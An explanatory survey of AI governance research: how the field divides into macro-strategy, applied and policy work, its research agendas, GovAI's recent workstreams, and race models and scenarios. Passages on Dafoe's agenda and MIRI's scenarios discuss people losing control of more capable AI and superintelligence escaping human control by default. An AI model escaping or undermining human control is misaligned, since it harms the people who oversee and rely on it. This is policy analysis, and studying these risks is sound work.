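# AI governance research: macro-strategy, applied studies and policy recommendations

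## The three kinds of AI governance research

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that influence how artificial intelligence affects society, and the work of shaping them. It includes laws that oblige companies to test their models before release, voluntary technical standards, and companies' internal rules about who approves new products. Research in the field is young and covers quite different questions, such as when AI systems might reach some level of ability, how states behaved when earlier technologies arrived, what the public thinks, and how a draft law should define "AI".

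AI governance researchers mostly produce documents, including books, journal articles, forum posts, submissions to public consultations and private memos for officials. Much important work is never published. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas, 2023) reviews the literature in more than a hundred pages, but Maas estimates that it covers at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions. The review counts research on other technologies as part of the field if it helps answer questions about AI. The field's terminology also varies. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone, plus nine terms for the tools people might use on it, such as "strategy", "policy" and "governance".

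*A Map to Navigate AI Governance*, which is widely used, divides the research into macro-strategy research, applied research and the design of policy recommendations. These are the first three of the seventeen activities it covers, which range from abstract research to fining companies. Maas records that Nicolas Moës and Caroline Jeanmaire published the map on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, on 14 February 2022.

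### The three strands

Macro-strategy research examines what AI governance should aim for and which political, technical and international dynamics will shape it. Researchers might forecast AI capabilities, use game theory to model rivalry between states, or try to describe ideal governance. Moës and Jeanmaire say this research is done by university centres, think tanks and a few government bodies that take a long view, such as the US Office of Net Assessment. They also include funders, who do it to decide on grants, so it can have an effect even if no official reads it. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about the risks from machines far more intelligent than people, is a typical example.

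The goal of macro-strategy research is often called strategic clarity, meaning well-founded agreement on which intermediate goals would improve the outcome of advanced AI. Maas distinguishes having well-founded views from agreeing on them, and is unsure that agreement is always desirable. When so much is unknown, a group of actors pursuing different views may do better than a consensus, provided they don't undo each other's work.

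Applied research studies AI in relation to one particular subject, such as employment, immigration policy, climate change or security. Some researchers take their topics from the priorities of a macro-strategic agenda. Others follow policy debates in the capital where they work, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, does with AI and security. Teams inside AI companies may study a question because the company needs it answered. Moës and Jeanmaire cite a report on the malicious uses of AI and how to prevent them as an example of applied research. A survey of what Americans want from AI policy would also count.

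Policy-recommendation work proposes what a specific ministry, regulator or parliament should do. Each recommendation is written for one jurisdiction, because the same idea needs a different legal basis in Brussels than in California. Think tanks, charities, government agencies and the policy teams of AI companies all do this work. The map's examples include *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on how Britain could become more resilient to extreme risks. Much of the work is less visible. Once officials regard someone as the expert on a topic, they ask for advice informally, and the expert may give it in a phone call instead of a report.

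Wording matters more in recommendations than in the other two strands, because a definition that would be only slightly off in a book can ruin a rule. In the 1990s, American export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. According to the Institute for Law & AI, officials had to update the number six times within a decade because computers kept getting faster.

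Each piece of work belongs to a strand, but most organisations work across more than one. The map lists the Centre for the Governance of AI under both macro-strategy and applied research, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology under both applied research and recommendations. It lists the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, under macro-strategy, but *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) includes *Future Proof* among the policy reports the institute's staff worked on. Even single documents can be hard to place. The map lists the Asilomar AI Principles both as an output of macro-strategy research and as an instrument of soft international governance.

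### One question asked three ways

Take an invented question: does AI help attackers break into power grids?

A macro-strategy researcher would treat the grid as one example of a broader problem. Does AI give attackers a lasting advantage, or only a head start until defenders adopt the same tools? If two rival states each believe the other could cut off their electricity, does that make them more cautious or quicker to strike? If attackers do gain, should governance aim to slow the spread of capable models or to harden likely targets? The answers are arguments, perhaps supported by a formal model, that nobody can check soon.

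An applied researcher has to narrow the question until it can be measured. For example, they could build a replica of a substation's control network, recruit forty people with ordinary IT skills, give half of them an AI model, and count how many in each group manage to open a circuit breaker. If nine of the twenty with the model succeeded, compared with four of the twenty without it, that would suggest the model helps, but a gap of that size among forty people could well be luck. The result would also cover only one model, which would be out of date within months, and would not show whether professional attackers, who already know how to do this, would gain anything.

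Policy recommendations are written for a particular decision-maker in a particular country. One might address whether Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, should make network companies test their defences every year against attackers who use AI. It would also need to cover whether Ofgem has the power to do this or Parliament would have to act first, who would pay, and what would happen to a company that fails. The trial is relevant to these questions, but so are household bills and the parliamentary timetable. The regulator needs a yes or no answer even if the trial's results are inconclusive.

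These three pieces of work can be done in any order. The regulator may face its problem the morning after an attack, before anyone has run a trial, and the trial can start without a theory of attack and defence. But the theory can give a reason to spend the money on grids rather than on hospitals or banks.

### From research to law

Moës and Jeanmaire do have an order in mind, at least where governments make binding rules. They call this path "hard governance" and liken its rhythm to that of a supply chain, in which each activity depends on decisions further up. It goes roughly like this:

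1. Macro-strategy researchers give some overall direction and set priorities.
2. Applied researchers produce specific findings.
3. Think tanks, interested parties or government agencies turn the findings into recommendations for one jurisdiction.
4. Advocates and lobbyists take the recommendations to legislators and their staff, or campaign in public.
5. Legislators weigh them against a great many other political, economic and legal considerations, and pass a law.
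6. Regulators and ministries issue guidance on what the law requires. Sometimes they ask standard-setting bodies to work out the technical detail.
7. Compliance staff in companies turn the rules into internal policy. Executives adjust, perhaps by dropping a product or leaving a market, and the change reaches the people who manage AI development.
8. Auditors and inspectors check the trail of records that the company leaves.
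9. Occasionally, some years later, evaluators look at whether the policy worked.

This chain looks more orderly than its authors think the world is. They write that macro-strategy research only "occasionally" informs applied research, which is the first link. They also allow for shortcuts. For example, a software engineer may have read *Superintelligence*, in which case the book has influenced AI development without any law in between. A month earlier, Clarke (2022) had laid out a similar spectrum of work in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, and warned that researchers also need to attend to what is politically feasible, so that insight also runs from the applied end to the foundational one.

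The map has one loop. Evaluators' results can lead to new applied research or new recommendations, but not to new macro-strategy research, which seems like a real gap. If a law failed because companies moved abroad to avoid it, a theory of international competition should account for that. The loop is also one of the least certain parts of the map, which reports a low understanding of policy evaluation and a high understanding of all three research strands. Some jurisdictions never evaluate their policies. Others use evaluation as a political weapon, and the results are little help in judging whether the policy worked.

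Research plays a smaller part in the two other paths that Moës and Jeanmaire describe. In self-governance by an industry, companies agree on norms or standards among themselves, usually prompted by a public backlash or a regulator's attention, and applied research only occasionally has an influence. Research plays no part in self-governance within a company, where employees or investors build a coalition and push the leadership to change a policy.

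The map leaves out five more paths, because the authors knew too little about them or found them too specific for an overview: military and national security governance, trade and supply chains, soft agreements between states, academic governance, and what happens outside the law. Export controls fall under trade, so the map doesn't show how a researcher's idea ends up in one. The map is also limited geographically, because the authors' experience comes mostly from the EU, the US, France and international bodies such as the OECD. They caution that advocacy works differently in China.

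### Where the word "macrostrategy" comes from

The word "macrostrategy" is older than the map and covers much more than AI. It comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study big-picture questions about civilisation. Bostrom uses the word to mean the study of how present-day actions connect to humanity's long-term outcomes. The institute worked on such questions from the start, but Sandberg, a long-time researcher there, says the term emerged only in its later years. It was in public use by 11 April 2016, when Bostrom gave a talk called "Macrostrategy" at the Bank of England (*One Bank Flagship Seminar by Professor Nick Bostrom*, 2016).

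Much of the work was a search for "crucial considerations", meaning facts or arguments that radically change which course of action is best. Sandberg compares finding one to discovering that you have been holding the map upside down. A good example is an argument that Bostrom published in 2003, before either the institute or the word existed. It starts from the view that what matters is the total amount of value in the future. The universe contains enormous resources that could support that value, and every year of delay in using them loses some, which seems to favour expanding into space as fast as possible. But delay loses only a tiny fraction of what is available over cosmic time, while extinction loses all of it, so the same premises support caution over speed.

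Macrostrategy need not involve AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page lists AI among the group's interests, alongside population ethics, human enhancement and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in so large a universe). The EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry, which credits Bostrom with pioneering the field, adds uploading brains into computers and manufacturing with atomic precision. Sandberg's history of the institute covers AI governance in its own chapter under technology, not under macrostrategy.

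Moës and Jeanmaire reversed this and made macro-strategy a part of AI governance. They probably worked from the institute's description. Its page refers to "complicated dynamics that are bound to shape" the future, and the map's definition applies the same words to AI governance.

The wider sense of macrostrategy is still in use. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* dates the institute's closure to April 2024 and lists a new post as founder of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. In the career guide *Macrostrategy research*, 80,000 Hours describes the work as usually several steps away from anything a policymaker could act on, and guesses that only dozens of people do the AI-relevant kind full-time. It treats AI governance research as a separate career with more time spent in policy circles, but acknowledges that serious macrostrategy is getting hard to do without some attention to AI.

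Much macrostrategy research was never meant to reach a legislature, so its failure to do so shouldn't count against it. It is fairer to judge the part about AI by whether it leads to law.

### Eight cases

Eight cases make a reasonable test of the map because they begin in different strands and have different outcomes. Models of an AI race between companies or states begin as macro-strategy research, as does the idea that computing power is a lever for controlling AI. The idea about computing power was adopted in export controls and legal thresholds. Nobody can enact a race model, so its influence, if any, has to be found in what other people chose to work on. Research on biological weapons and on employment begins in the applied strand, with a single subject and at least some data. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI and the American laws on frontier AI start closer to policy recommendations,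 where someone has to draft a bill.

The remaining two cases test the framework where it looks weakest. The first is China, where a framework based mainly on European and American experience may not apply. The second is the interaction between researchers, advocates and funders, whom the framework treats as separate groups although they are often the same people.

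## How research agendas have divided the field since 2018

Newcomers to a young field often pick their topics from a research agenda, a document that sets out questions for others to answer. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) is the best-known one for this field. Dafoe wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. The agenda is 53 pages long, and he warned that it could feel like a "firehose" of questions. He didn't rank them. He thought researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests, and suggested starting with whichever questions grabbed them most.

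Dafoe concentrated on four extreme risks. AI could make dictatorships very hard to overthrow. It could give a great power a reason to start a preventive war, or speed up a crisis until nobody could manage it. People could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. And even if none of this happened, constant competition could force everyone to give up what they value in order to keep up. To make the task concrete, he asked readers to imagine that a leading AI company realises, a year from now, that a big push lasting six to 24 months would probably give it superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, persuasion or strategy. He saw AI governance research as preparation for deciding what the company and the world's governments should do in situations like that.

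### Dafoe's three clusters

Dafoe grouped the questions into three clusters and compared them to the problems of building a new city. Building one requires knowing the cost and strength of steel (the technical landscape), and understanding what developers, residents and businesses each want and how to stop them harming one another (AI politics). It also requires working out what a good city would look like, so that people can agree on a plan (ideal governance).

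The technical landscape covers what AI might be able to do, when, and at what risk. One question is whether progress will be gradual or sudden. A sudden jump could follow from an "overhang", such as a huge stock of computers ready to run a better algorithm as soon as somebody finds it. Dafoe put this question at the start because a sudden jump would make it pointless to do much of his other proposed research, which concerns the order in which abilities will arrive. Another question is how much safety costs. Optimists think that preventing catastrophes would add 1–10% to the cost of developing a system, others think 10–100%, and pessimists more than 100%. Competing companies might well absorb an extra 5%, but if safety doubled the cost, governments might need drastic measures to make companies pay for it.

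AI politics covers subjects from voters to nuclear powers. The questions include whether autonomous weapons would remove a check on dictators, who have always needed officers and soldiers willing to carry out repression, and whether countries will invest heavily in national AI champions. Others are when a government would take over AI research or make it secret, and how rival states could avoid or end a race. Here Dafoe came closest to a proposal, with four possible international agencies of increasing strength. The first would only set safety standards. The second would also check compliance and authorise sanctions. The third could enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would develop advanced AI itself and have a monopoly on it.

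Researchers of ideal governance study what governance systems people would build if they could cooperate. They ask which values different cultures share, how to stop a dangerous project with the least intrusion, and which institutions could resist both a would-be dictator and an oppressive majority. Dafoe called this cluster the least developed, both in the agenda and in the field. He advised researchers to learn from political scientists and recruit them instead of trying to reinvent good government.

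Nearly all of Dafoe's agenda is macro-strategy research. The main exceptions are short sections on job losses, public opinion and near-term security problems such as AI-assisted hacking, and Dafoe connected even these to larger questions. He wanted to measure job losses partly to foresee what voters would demand, and he described many near-term security problems as "lite" versions of later ones. He noted that leaders of governments and companies were already asking for policy guidance, but no section is about what a particular ministry or parliament should do.

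The fit is so close partly because Moës and Jeanmaire seem to have drawn on Dafoe's agenda for their map. Their examples of macro-strategy research include the technical landscape, domestic and mass politics, international security, ideal governance, values and principles, and positive visions, all of which are headings in the agenda. They also give the agenda itself as a typical product of such research. "Macro-strategy" on their map therefore means roughly the research Dafoe asked for.

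### Sorting by goal or by subject

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson instead divided research by how high-level its goal is. They wrote for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss). Values research is about what is worth wanting. Strategy research is about how best to reach a given broad goal, such as minimising existential risk, and includes questions like how to split resources between risks. Tactics research is about how to carry out one piece of the resulting plan. Their example is how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments on AI. All three levels also need what they call informing research, which gathers facts about the world, and improvement research, which develops better research methods.

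They also proposed a theory of when work at each level is most valuable. In their model, progress at any level is slow at first, because the questions above it are unsettled and the concepts are muddled. It speeds up as each result suggests new questions, then slows again once the remaining questions are intractable or need information that nobody has. By then, work at the level below is more productive. A field should therefore shift its effort from values to strategy to tactics as it matures, while keeping some people at every level.

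Rozendal and colleagues thought that research on existential risk was still at the strategy stage, and that acting too soon could do harm. For example, approaching the wrong officials, or approaching them badly, may make governments take the subject less seriously. This worry is reasonable, but they had an interest in the conclusion, because they also wrote the article to explain why they had founded an organisation for strategy research. They proposed the S-shaped curves in their model without measuring them.

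Clarke drew on Convergence's work but left out values research and added stages closer to government. Strategy research produces goals, tactics research produces plans, and policy development turns the plans into requests that an official could act on, followed by advocacy and implementation. One of Clarke's examples of tactics research is the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extraordinary profits, which could reduce inequality and the temptation to race. Clarke guessed in early 2022 that only about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for its very long-term effects.

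Clarke pointed out that strategy research can be narrow. For example, how much computation the human brain does affects estimates of when AI might transform the world, and so whether there is time to build a large field of experts slowly.

A commenter on Moës and Jeanmaire's map objected that it sorts research by the scope of its subject, while Clarke sorts research by the scope of its goals. The commenter suspected that Clarke's way was better for deciding what to work out first, because choosing good low-level goals requires knowing which high-level goals are good, but research on one subject doesn't have to wait for research that covers all subjects.

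The Center for Security and Emerging Technology traced the semiconductor supply chain, identifying which companies and countries make advanced chips and the machinery for them. On the map of the field, this is applied research because it covers a single subject, but Clarke counts it as strategy research, presumably because knowing who controls the chips helps to decide what governance should aim for.

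The other is *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a January 2025 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, summarised in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as making phone calls or buying things online. Chan and colleagues propose shared technical systems to govern how agents interact with the world, for example a protocol that ties each agent to a user who is accountable for it. Agents could work in any industry, so the paper has no single subject and would have to go under macro-strategy on the map. By Clarke's test it is tactics research, because it offers a plan for reaching goals the researchers had already chosen.

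The commenter seems to be right about the order. Clarke even saw reasons to do tactics research before anyone has settled on a goal, such as building expertise and credibility. But sorting by goals depends on what the researchers had in mind. The study of the chip supply chain would be tactics research for someone who had already decided to restrict exports. The map is easier to apply to other people's work because a paper's subject is usually obvious from its title.

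### Research that the three strands don't fit

Maas sorts the literature into three stages of argument. Problem-clarifying research covers how AI will develop, who will build it, and when rules are likely to work. Option-identifying research covers who could address these problems, what powers they have, and how others could influence them. Prescriptive research recommends what they should do.

This allows for a kind of research that the map leaves out. A study of all the ways chip makers or standards bodies could influence AI developers is useful groundwork for policy recommendations, though it makes none itself and isn't big-picture theory. Maas also found that in 2023 there was more organised literature on the problem, especially its technical side, than on concrete proposals. The proposals depend on a view of the problem, so researchers who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive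 may recommend opposite policies even if they agree about how governments work.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) covers technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI, a type of work that fits even less well. Technical researchers can show that a problem needs attention, for instance by tracking how convincing AI-generated video has become. They can also tell decision-makers which of their options would work. For example, watermarks, which are hidden signals in AI-generated content that software can detect, are popular with policymakers, but it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for what policymakers want. Finally, researchers can create new options, such as by developing reliable ways to test models, without which there is little point in requiring outside audits.

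The paper arranges the open problems in a grid. One side has six capacities:

- assessing AI systems
- getting access to them
- verifying claims about them
- keeping them secure
- turning principles and laws into technical requirements
- monitoring how the industry develops.

The other side has four targets: data, computing power, models and deployment. Pairing verification with computing power gives the problem of how to check where a chip is and what it is doing. Pairing access with data gives the problem of how outsiders could study a company's training data without violating anyone's privacy.

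Technical AI governance is too specific to count as macro-strategy research. Most of it isn't an applied study of AI and one subject, such as employment, and it doesn't make policy recommendations to one jurisdiction. It also differs from AI safety research because it doesn't directly aim to make AI systems safer. Reuel and colleagues present it as a complement to agendas like Dafoe's. Dafoe argued that there is a danger of a race that sacrifices safety, and engineers can ask which security mechanisms would help. Reuel and colleagues caution that some of these tools could be abused. A government that can monitor chips to find dangerous AI projects can also spy on people who use them for legitimate purposes. Moës and five researchers from GovAI are among the paper's authors, so rivalry between schools of thought doesn't explain why the map has no category for this work.

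Funders divide up the field too, because applicants need to know what they can get money for. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited ideas in six areas. (The grantmaker changed its name from Open Philanthropy.)

- Technical AI governance.
- Policy development, which means working out proposals in enough detail for governments to debate and implement them.
- Frontier company policy, meaning rules that leading AI companies could adopt voluntarily or under a legal requirement.
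- International AI governance.
- Law, including questions of liability and competition.
- Strategic analysis and threat modelling.

Of the areas, only strategic analysis and threat modelling is clearly macro-strategy research, although some of the international work would also count. Several others are defined by who would use the results, such as a government, a company or a group of states. Frontier company policy fits the map especially poorly because the map defines recommendations by jurisdiction, and a company isn't a jurisdiction. The call covered only work relevant to global catastrophes, so an ordinary study of AI and wages wouldn't have qualified. It closed on 25 January 2026, when Coefficient Giving shifted more staff time to looking for important gaps itself.

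Researchers' lists of questions became more specific as governments began to act. In *AI governance and strategy*, Barnard and Robertson compiled a list after the EU had passed its AI Act, with separate questions for Britain, the US and the EU. They ask whether Britain could set up an AI regulator similar to its Financial Conduct Authority, and whether anyone can improve the US Department of Homeland Security, which had a poor reputation and a new role in AI. They also ask when safety groups should have documents ready for the EU's standard-setting process.

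Barnard and Robertson also wanted better statistics. Researchers had written many case studies of regulation in other industries, but the two knew of no estimate of how much a new regulatory agency reduces accidents on average. Neither had held a job in AI governance, so their priorities may be weak evidence of the field's, but they drew heavily on other people's lists. Their list also still included macro-strategy, and they considered questions about China, such as how likely an arms race with the US is, among the most crucial.

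### What GovAI works on now

GovAI has existed throughout this period, so its history can help show whether the work changed along with the agendas. It started at Yale in 2016, moved to Oxford, and became an independent non-profit in 2021. GovAI (2026) says its mission has always been to help "decision-makers" navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI. But when it relaunched as a non-profit, it wrote that it was helping "humanity" do so, the word Dafoe had also used in 2018. The newer wording better describes the institute today.

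In 2025 GovAI enlarged its research team from 11 to 17 and its full-time staff from about 30 to 40. It moved from Oxford to London, and its spending nearly doubled to $11.9 million. It had six main workstreams:

| Workstream | Example from 2025 | Closest strand |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | How outsiders could check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks | Recommendations, but to companies |
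| Threat modelling | How far AI raises the risk of biological attacks | Applied research |
| US policy | How the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs | Policy-recommendation work |
| Economics of AI | A randomised trial of AI tools in legal work | Applied research |
| Regulatory design | A flexible British regulator for advanced AI | Policy-recommendation work |
| Agent governance | Shared technical systems for AI agents | Technical AI governance |

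(A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if they appear.)

None of these workstreams is mainly about races between states, the future of democracy or ideal governance. Judging by their titles and summaries, only about five of the 28 publications that GovAI lists for 2025 would have been typical answers to Dafoe's questions. One, by Toby Ord, is about what it would mean for governance if AI improved by using more computing power while answering a question. Another is about how countries could share the benefits of AI.

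GovAI also puts a lot of effort into training people, which Clarke left off the spectrum because it builds the field instead of contributing directly to policy. Applications for its three-month fellowships nearly doubled in 2025, to 18,000. About 60% of fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship.

Much of the recent expansion has been in Washington. GovAI held its first fellowship there in October 2025 and hired two visiting researchers to work on American policy. It planned to open an office in the city in 2026 and had done so by August, according to its job advertisement for a *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* (2026). GovAI also advertised for a *DC Chief of Staff* to help shape its Washington strategy and build its team and relationships there. It planned to run its policy course for congressional and executive staff.

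I doubt that the work changed for the reasons in Rozendal and colleagues' model, in which a field moves on to more specific research once the strategic questions are largely settled or have proved intractable.

When Clarke wrote in 2022, surveyed researchers disagreed widely about the size and causes of AI risks, and the field has hardly reached a consensus since.

Demand for advice is a simpler explanation. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, writes that decision-makers often lack basic facts, such as how much AI is raising productivity or whether it makes any form of terrorism meaningfully easier. In 2025, companies writing safety frameworks and governments writing rules asked GovAI for advice more and more often. Its risk management team expected to work largely on compliance in 2026, helping companies meet legal requirements that California, New York and the EU had introduced since Dafoe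 wrote his agenda.

GovAI still does some macro-strategy research. It lists international cooperation, US–China relations and AI forecasting among its areas of expertise, and in September 2025 it co-hosted a discussion of whether Britain could mediate between the US and China. Its plans for 2026 included new work on how states use AI, including for military purposes, and on the effects of automating AI research. Both topics would have fit within Dafoe's agenda.

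Smaller groups now do much of the more speculative work. Forethought, founded in mid-2024 by Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar, calls itself an AI macrostrategy group. It began with two agendas. One covers how to prepare for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up technological progress so much that people face new weapons of mass destruction, automated armies and possible dictatorships in quick succession. The other covers how to reach a very good future rather than just avoid disaster, and includes questions such as who should get the resources of space. This second agenda is close to ideal governance, the cluster that Dafoe called the least developed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, also published a largely macro-strategic agenda in 2025.

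Forethought's founders planned to share their ideas mostly with specialists in think tanks, companies and government, rather than work directly with policymakers. GovAI's researchers are an obvious audience, so the two organisations could form the first link in Moës and Jeanmaire's chain, from macro-strategy to applied research. Their shared interest in the automation of AI research is weak evidence that ideas pass from one to the other, because AI companies are already automating their research and anyone in the field would notice.

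If this is a division of labour, the two organisations have very unequal funding. Forethought intended to stay small. At its launch it had enough money to last until about March 2026 and was looking for another $1–2 million. GovAI spent several times that amount in 2025 alone. GovAI may also divide the work further, since in 2026 it was offering founders a year of support and $150,000 in seed funding to start new projects and organisations.

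## Race models and scenarios of the AI transition

The fear that competition will make AI developers careless is older than Dafoe's agenda. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk mathematically. The paper is pure macro-strategy research, since it uses no data and is not about any particular country or law.

### A race in which caution costs time

In one race model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a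 30% chance of causing a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity". Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins, while those with an enmity of 1 think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ represents how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 10, dropping precautions rarely changes who wins the race.

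Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth about 0.01 because winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005, so the team gains overall. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain from another small cut equals the loss. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

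The chance of disaster is now 50%. Each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, so both would prefer that everyone take full precautions, but neither can bring that about alone. In general, the safety level in this version is µ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1.

The risk also depends on what the teams know about each other's capability. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and the other 0.5. If each knows only its own capability, its best safety level is half that number. The stronger team then wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the risk is 60%. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, the size of its lead, because otherwise the weaker team could overtake it by abandoning nearly all precautions. The risk is then 70%.

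Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every column of the table, more teams raise the risk and less enmity lowers it. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At low enmity, however, the race can be safer if everyone's capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take safety risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams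 to about 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams in 2013 were close to the ignorant case, since nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Developers now publish benchmark scores with every release, so the right-hand column seems more accurate. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology, merging projects, and favouring technical approaches in which carelessness brings little advantage. They acknowledge that keeping capabilities secret could undermine the trust needed for an agreement.

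Nobody has measured µ or enmity, so these percentages don't estimate real danger. The model also has only one winner, and the teams can affect each other only by going faster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all the companies equally. That paper uses the race model to study the Windfall Clause, the profit-sharing promise that Clarke counted as tactics research. In the model, the promise lowers enmity because the losers get something if a rival succeeds.

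### Why models gave way to scenarios

Researchers still write race models, and still cite this one, but the results depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe is, contrary to the common intuition that a big enough one would make everyone hold back. Presumably this is because a player who waits still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes it. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model how self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

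*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs assumed by supporters of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can. Supporters see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. The paper argues that they overestimate what the winner would get, and that one state's racing makes its opponent more likely to race too. If so, racing isn't in a state's own interest. This disagreement is empirical, and a payoff matrix can't settle it because anyone who fills in the payoffs has already taken a side.

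Scenarios, which are concrete stories about how events could unfold, make this argument easier to have. They can include events that a model with four variables leaves out, such as a government taking over a company, bombing a data centre or signing a treaty. However, their conclusions can't be proved the way a model's can.

Formal work has continued alongside the scenarios. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) is another theoretical race paper that builds on the economics of innovation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites both the 2013 model and a recent scenario.

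### Four futures and 400 questions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its history on the technical problem of making AI safe, and began to shift towards policy in 2023. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), describes four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions under them.

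In the first, countries build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. They later use it for a halt that could last decades. In the second, the US government runs a national project to build superintelligence before anyone else and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. The third, "Light-Touch", is roughly the present situation, with private companies in charge. In the fourth, the great powers hold back because each threatens to sabotage the other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of each:

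| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or bad values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and they follow largely from the belief that superintelligence built soon would by default escape human control and probably cause human extinction. The agenda mostly supports this belief by citing earlier work. Someone who thinks control is an easier problem would rate the national project quite differently. Barnett and Scher say that sceptics should still want an Off Switch, because the same monitoring would help against terrorists. They admit that a government could abuse it, and that a halt isn't a complete strategy, since somebody has to decide what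 happens afterwards.

Barnett and Scher ask more specific questions than Dafoe does, such as how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, how anyone could measure the American lead, and which computers inspectors would have to watch once a halt had begun. They mark some as best suited to people inside the US government or to AI developers, and concede that many are still a step or two away from being research projects.

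Their fourth scenario resembles the deterrence argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. The paper argues that if a state seems about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, its rivals will interfere with the project. Since every state expects this, none gets that far, and AI stays below a dangerous level without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

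Barnett and Scher reply that such a standoff depends on demanding conditions. States must be able to see each other's projects and disrupt one in less time than it needs to succeed. Security at AI companies must be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough to let foreign governments in. These conditions probably hold while training takes many thousands of advanced chips in huge data centres, but might not if smaller projects could train comparable models. Nobody knows whether sabotage would end the dispute or start a war. Barnett and Scher suspect that keeping the standoff stable would take so much monitoring that it would resemble their Off Switch.

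In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. The deterrence proposal of Hendrycks and colleagues, however, depends on states knowing about each other's projects, because a state can't deter a project it can't see. The effect of information differs because a team that can respond to a close rival only by cutting safety is better off not knowing about it, while a state that can threaten the rival or negotiate with it may be better off knowing. Transparency rules could therefore make a race worse if they come without any means of restraint.

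### *AI 2027* as a forecast

In *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and soon have superhuman systems. Deterrence plays little part in it. They wanted the story to be as accurate as possible, and said they weren't recommending anything. In one ending the race continues, and in the other it slows down.

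Kokotajlo and his coauthors wrote the first period of AI 2027, up to mid-2025, then asked what would follow from it, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started over. They drew on trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. They later added a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome that started from roughly the same premises.

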